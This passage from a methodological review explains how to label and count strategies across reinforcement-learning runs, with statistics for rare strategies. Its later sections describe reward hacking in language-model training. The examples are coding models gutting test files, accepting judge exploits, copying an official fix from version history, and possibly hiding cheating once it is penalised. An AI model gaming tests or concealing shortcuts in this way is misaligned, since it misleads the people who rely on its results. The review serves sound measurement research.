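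This is strong evidence that policies with equal returns can have different risks of failure. The evidence for a link to gait is weaker, because it rests on pictures of selected policies, and Rahn and colleagues didn't count how many policies used each gait. The 600 policies also come from only 60 runs, so they are not all independent.

A single agent can also use more than one strategy. Clary and colleagues found two-peaked Q\*bert scores within individual A2C agents, which may be an example. They collected only end-of-game scores, so an agent might have switched between two strategies from game to game, or followed one strategy that often failed at the same point. Anyone who counts strategies therefore needs to look at several episodes per run and decide in advance how to treat a run that shows two strategies.

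### Ways to label a run

| Method | Input | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | Videos of several episodes per run | Minutes per run, plus time to agree on labels | Viewers disagree, or see what they expect |
| Hand-made descriptors | The simulator's record of positions, angles and contacts | A little code for each body or game | Nobody wrote a descriptor for the strategy that turns up |
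| Clustering | The same record, without labels | Little computation, but a lot of checking | The groups depend on the settings, and rare strategies disappear into common ones |
| Language model | Code, transcripts or a written summary | One or more model calls per run | Confident mistakes, and cases that never reach the model |

Human viewers can recognise a strategy that nobody expected, which makes them the natural starting point. They should work without seeing the returns, since a viewer who knows that a run scored badly may be quicker to call its gait clumsy. Two viewers can label the same runs separately to test whether the labels are reliable, but their raw agreement can mislead when a strategy is rare. Suppose each viewer marks three of 100 runs as exploits, and they choose entirely different runs. They still agree on 94 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

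$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, $0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.942$. Kappa is about −0.03, so the viewers agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

Descriptors are numbers that a program calculates from the simulator's record. Three would probably be enough to tell apart the gaits of Mania and colleagues' Humanoids. A one-legged hopper keeps one foot off the ground nearly all the time, a backwards walker faces away from its direction of travel, and a swirling body turns in many full circles. For an Atari game, a map of the places an agent visits would show whether it finishes missions or stays in one spot collecting points.

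Two different strategies can still have similar simple averages. A cartwheeling cheetah spends about half its time upside down, and so does one that runs for 500 steps and then lies on its back. Counting complete turns as well would distinguish them.

Clustering groups similar behaviour without a list of strategies. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, tried it on one TD3 agent that ran well on HalfCheetah, with an average return of 9,668. They took the 17 observed numbers at each of 5,000 steps and compressed them to two dimensions. They then divided the points into $K$ clusters, for every $K$ from 2 to 20, and kept the $K$ that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. The measure of unpredictability was

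$$H_c(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step falls in cluster $j$. The result was ten clusters, which the agent passed through in a roughly repeating order, like the phases of a stride.

These clusters group moments within one agent's gait, not strategies across runs. A researcher could extend the method by pooling steps from many runs, then comparing how much time each run spends in each cluster. But Yasui and colleagues used a clustering rule that readily merges small groups, so an exploit that appears in one run out of 100 might be absorbed into a larger cluster unless it looked very different. Nothing in the method ensures that the clusters match the distinctions that matter to the designer, either.

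A language model can label any strategy that someone can describe in writing. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a coding model at programming problems where it could cheat, for example by editing the tests. GPT-5.4 sorted 136,900 of them into eight categories, using the problem, the code, the changes to the tests and the results of running them. A second language model checked 107,035 attempts and agreed on whether they were shortcuts in 95.9% of cases (κ = 0.90). A human annotator, who read the code with a language model's help, agreed with 97.0% of the final labels in a sample of 305.

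The larger error came from choosing which attempts to label. Jiang and colleagues had at first skipped some attempts, including those with very short solutions. When they checked a random sample of 1,000 skipped attempts, they found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without writing any solution, so the filter had removed some of the crudest cheating in the collection. Labeling more of the skipped attempts added 8,413 shortcuts to the dataset.

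### When two behaviours are one strategy

If six of 100 Humanoids hop on the left leg and four on the right, a researcher could count one strategy with a frequency of 10% or two with frequencies of 6% and 4%. Both counts are correct, but a researcher who decides how to count after seeing the runs can make almost any strategy look rare or common.

How to group runs should depend on what the count is for. For exploits, a practical rule is to group two runs together if the same repair would stop both. By that rule, a left-footed and a right-footed cheetah that both benefit from the same contact error share an exploit. For ordinary gaits, the consequences may matter more. Someone comparing learning algorithms might count the two Hopper policies in Rahn and colleagues' example as one strategy because both hop, but someone putting one of them on a robot would want to know which was more likely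 to fall.

Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of pairs of TD3 policies with similar returns. Returns typically stayed high across all blends of two policies from the same run, but blends of policies from different runs often did very badly. These failures don't show that the runs had learned different strategies, because two networks can compute exactly the same actions with their internal units in a different order, and a blend of those networks could also fail.

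Researchers can define the strategies while watching a first batch of runs, then apply those definitions unchanged to a fresh batch. A category for unclear cases helps because forcing every run into a named strategy adds errors to the counts of rare strategies.

### Reporting a frequency

If $k$ of $n$ runs show a strategy, the estimated frequency is $k/n$. The familiar interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works poorly for rare strategies. For three runs out of 100 it extends from −0.3% to 6.3%, and for none out of ten it has no width at all. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids both problems. Its limits, $p_L$ and $p_U$, are the frequencies at which the observed count would be only just plausible:

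$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

$X$ is the number of runs out of $n$ that would show the strategy if its true frequency were $p_L$ or $p_U$. If three out of 100 runs show the strategy, the 95% interval for its true frequency is 0.6% to 8.5%.

If no run shows the strategy, only the upper limit is of interest. For ten runs it solves

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$$

which gives about 26%. (A two-sided interval uses 0.025 and extends to 31%.) So a paper that saw no exploit in ten runs can't rule out that a quarter of all runs would end in one.

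A count of zero exploits also means little if the agents hardly learned anything, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small follow-up to a method for preventing reward hacking, includes this caution about its own results. A fair report would give the number of exploits both among all runs and among those where the agent learned something.

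Errors in labelling matter more for rare strategies than for common ones. If a labelling method detects a fraction $s$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, the expected share of flagged runs is

$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

With a true frequency of 3%, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$, the method flags 4.8% of runs, and two in five of those are mistakes. The 2% error rate therefore inflates the estimate by more than half. A rare strategy produces few flagged runs, so a person can check them all. Missed cases are harder to find, and a person has to check a sample of the unflagged runs to look for them.

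The next table sketches how a paper could report returns and strategies together. The numbers are invented, for 100 HalfCheetah runs of one algorithm:

| Final strategy | Runs | 95% interval for frequency | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on its feet | 76 | 66% to 84% | 4,900 |
| Slides on its back | 14 | 8% to 22% | 3,100 |
| Barely moves | 5 | 2% to 11% | 100 |
| Cartwheels | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 50,000 |
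| Unclear | 2 | 0.2% to 7% | 4,000 |
| All runs | 100 | – | 5,743 |

The overall mean is higher than the mean of every group except the three cartwheeling runs. A reader who considers cartwheels illegitimate can exclude those runs and get a mean of 4,374. The table takes up little more space than a mean with a confidence interval, and readers could use it to rank algorithms using only the strategies they accept.

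### Reward hacking in language models, run by run

Some recent papers on training language models by reinforcement learning report reward hacking, their usual name for exploits, for each run separately.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with the verdict of another language model as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that is just an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues listed 14 kinds of empty answer. The untrained model almost never produced them, so they added examples in a preliminary stage of training. They counted an exploit when the share of wrong but accepted answers of one kind was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two tests in a row.

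Of 21 runs on hard problems with planted examples, 12 developed an exploit. None of the 12 such runs on easy problems did, and neither did any of three runs without planted examples. For each run with an exploit, Lyu and colleagues name the kind of answer that came first. They could also predict it from a simple product:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model produces the answer} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

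In all 12 runs, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first exploit in only six.

A 95% interval for the figure of 12 out of 21 would run from about 37% to 76% if the runs were independent, but they shared three starting models and used several different judges. Changing the seed also changed how many examples of each kind of answer Lyu and colleagues had planted, so the differences between runs don't come from chance alone. The count also depends on when the researcher looks. Six later runs had only two kinds of planted answer, and in three of them the second kind had replaced the first by the end of training, so a table of final strategies would leave out the earlier exploit.

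In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used far more runs. They trained coding models 325 times under 33 training recipes, with about ten seeds for most recipes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of a run's answers were hacks. When they split a recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median steps differed by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. Five seeds therefore give only a rough idea of when hacking usually takes over. For runs that never reached 50% hacks, they recorded the last training step, which makes these runs look like ones that reached it late. Reporting the number of such runs separately would fix this.

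The clearest side-by-side report is in an appendix to *HACKTRACE*. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on short programming tasks with one visible test and several hidden ones, and rewarded it for passing the visible test. They did this with ten seeds, and with ten more while penalising answers that a detector considered dishonest. A run counted as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all tests by more than 30 percentage points, and as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. The averages here come from their figures for each seed:

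| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 runs | 2 runs |
| Collapsed | 2 runs | 1 run |
| Neither | 1 run | 7 runs |
| Average pass rate, visible test | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Average pass rate, all tests | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Someone who saw only the average score on the visible test, which is nearly what the training rewarded, would conclude that the penalty made the model worse. No run scored close to the 68.5% average, because seven runs scored at least 90% and the other three scored below 10%.

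Seven hacking runs out of ten still leave the true frequency uncertain, with an exact interval of 35% to 93%. Counting answers instead of runs would make the interval too narrow, because answers from the same run share a training history, and a new seed could produce a run that hacks or one that doesn't. The ten runs without a penalty produced 600 test answers, of which 67% passed the visible test but not the hidden ones. Treating these answers as independent would give an interval of only 64% to 71%.

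The labels also depend on the cut-offs. Two of the penalised runs had gaps of 33 and 25 points, a difference of five problems out of 60, but only the run with the larger gap counts as hacking. Only one run without a penalty received neither label. It passed the visible test on five problems but didn't pass all the tests on any problem. Jiang and colleagues call this run "alive and honest", though they note that the description doesn't establish real honesty.

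### Whether averages still dominate

Papers about reward hacking are less likely to report only an average score, because their subject is behaviour, but they often report an average rate of hacking instead. The main tables of *HACKTRACE* average over seeds. One entry gives a cheating rate of 50.9% over six seeds, with an interval from 17.5% to 83.8%. An interval that wide suggests that some runs cheated nearly always and others hardly at all, which is the same problem as an average return that falls between two peaks.

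*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports hacking rates by model and stage of training. On one coding benchmark, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 3% to 17% after reinforcement learning. Because the rate is a share of solutions, 17% could mean that every training run would cheat occasionally or that a few would cheat constantly. Only repeated runs can show which is true. The pilot results in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which trains agents in a small simulated world, come mostly from single seeds. The paper identifies the lack of averages over several seeds with confidence intervals as a gap, but not the lack of a count of strategies across runs.

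Outside this specialty, the old habit seems largely unchanged, as in the language-model studies that base a main result on one run. Nobody appears to have surveyed the field, so this impression comes from a few papers. Verma adds that published runs are the small fraction that worked. If so, readers couldn't work out from published papers how often training ends in an exploit.

### How transcripts change the cost

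Labelling strategies is much easier for language models than for simulated bodies, because a transcript often records what happened in words, while a video of a simulated cheetah does not. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for several kinds of task, describes a model that was supposed to repair a fault in a software project. It ran a command that shows past changes to the code, found the official fix, and applied it. One line of the transcript is enough to identify the exploit.

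Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label 136,900 attempts. A person spending one minute on each would need about 2,280 hours, more than a working year. Rules require even fewer resources than a model, and Deng and colleagues used them to label more than 19 million answers as correct, hacking or other. Training the models took around 9,000 GPU hours, with each run of the larger model taking about 49 hours, so most of the resources needed to count strategies now go to the extra runs rather than the labels.

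Some strategies may become harder to identify. In one part of the *HACKTRACE* collection, 93% of the cheating solutions included a comment identifying the shortcut. The instructions told the model that printing the expected answers would count as success, so there was no reason to hide the shortcut. A model penalized for visible cheating during training might leave less evidence in its code.

Rules also miss some hacks by design. In one of Deng and colleagues' two settings, an answer counted as a hack only if it passed every example in the prompt and failed every hidden test. A program that memorised the examples and passed one hidden test by luck went into the "other" category. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a manual check of 400 submissions that a rule had flagged as hacks confirmed them all. A false-positive share above 1% is therefore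 unlikely for that rule, but measuring how many hacks it missed would require a similar check of the submissions it did not flag.
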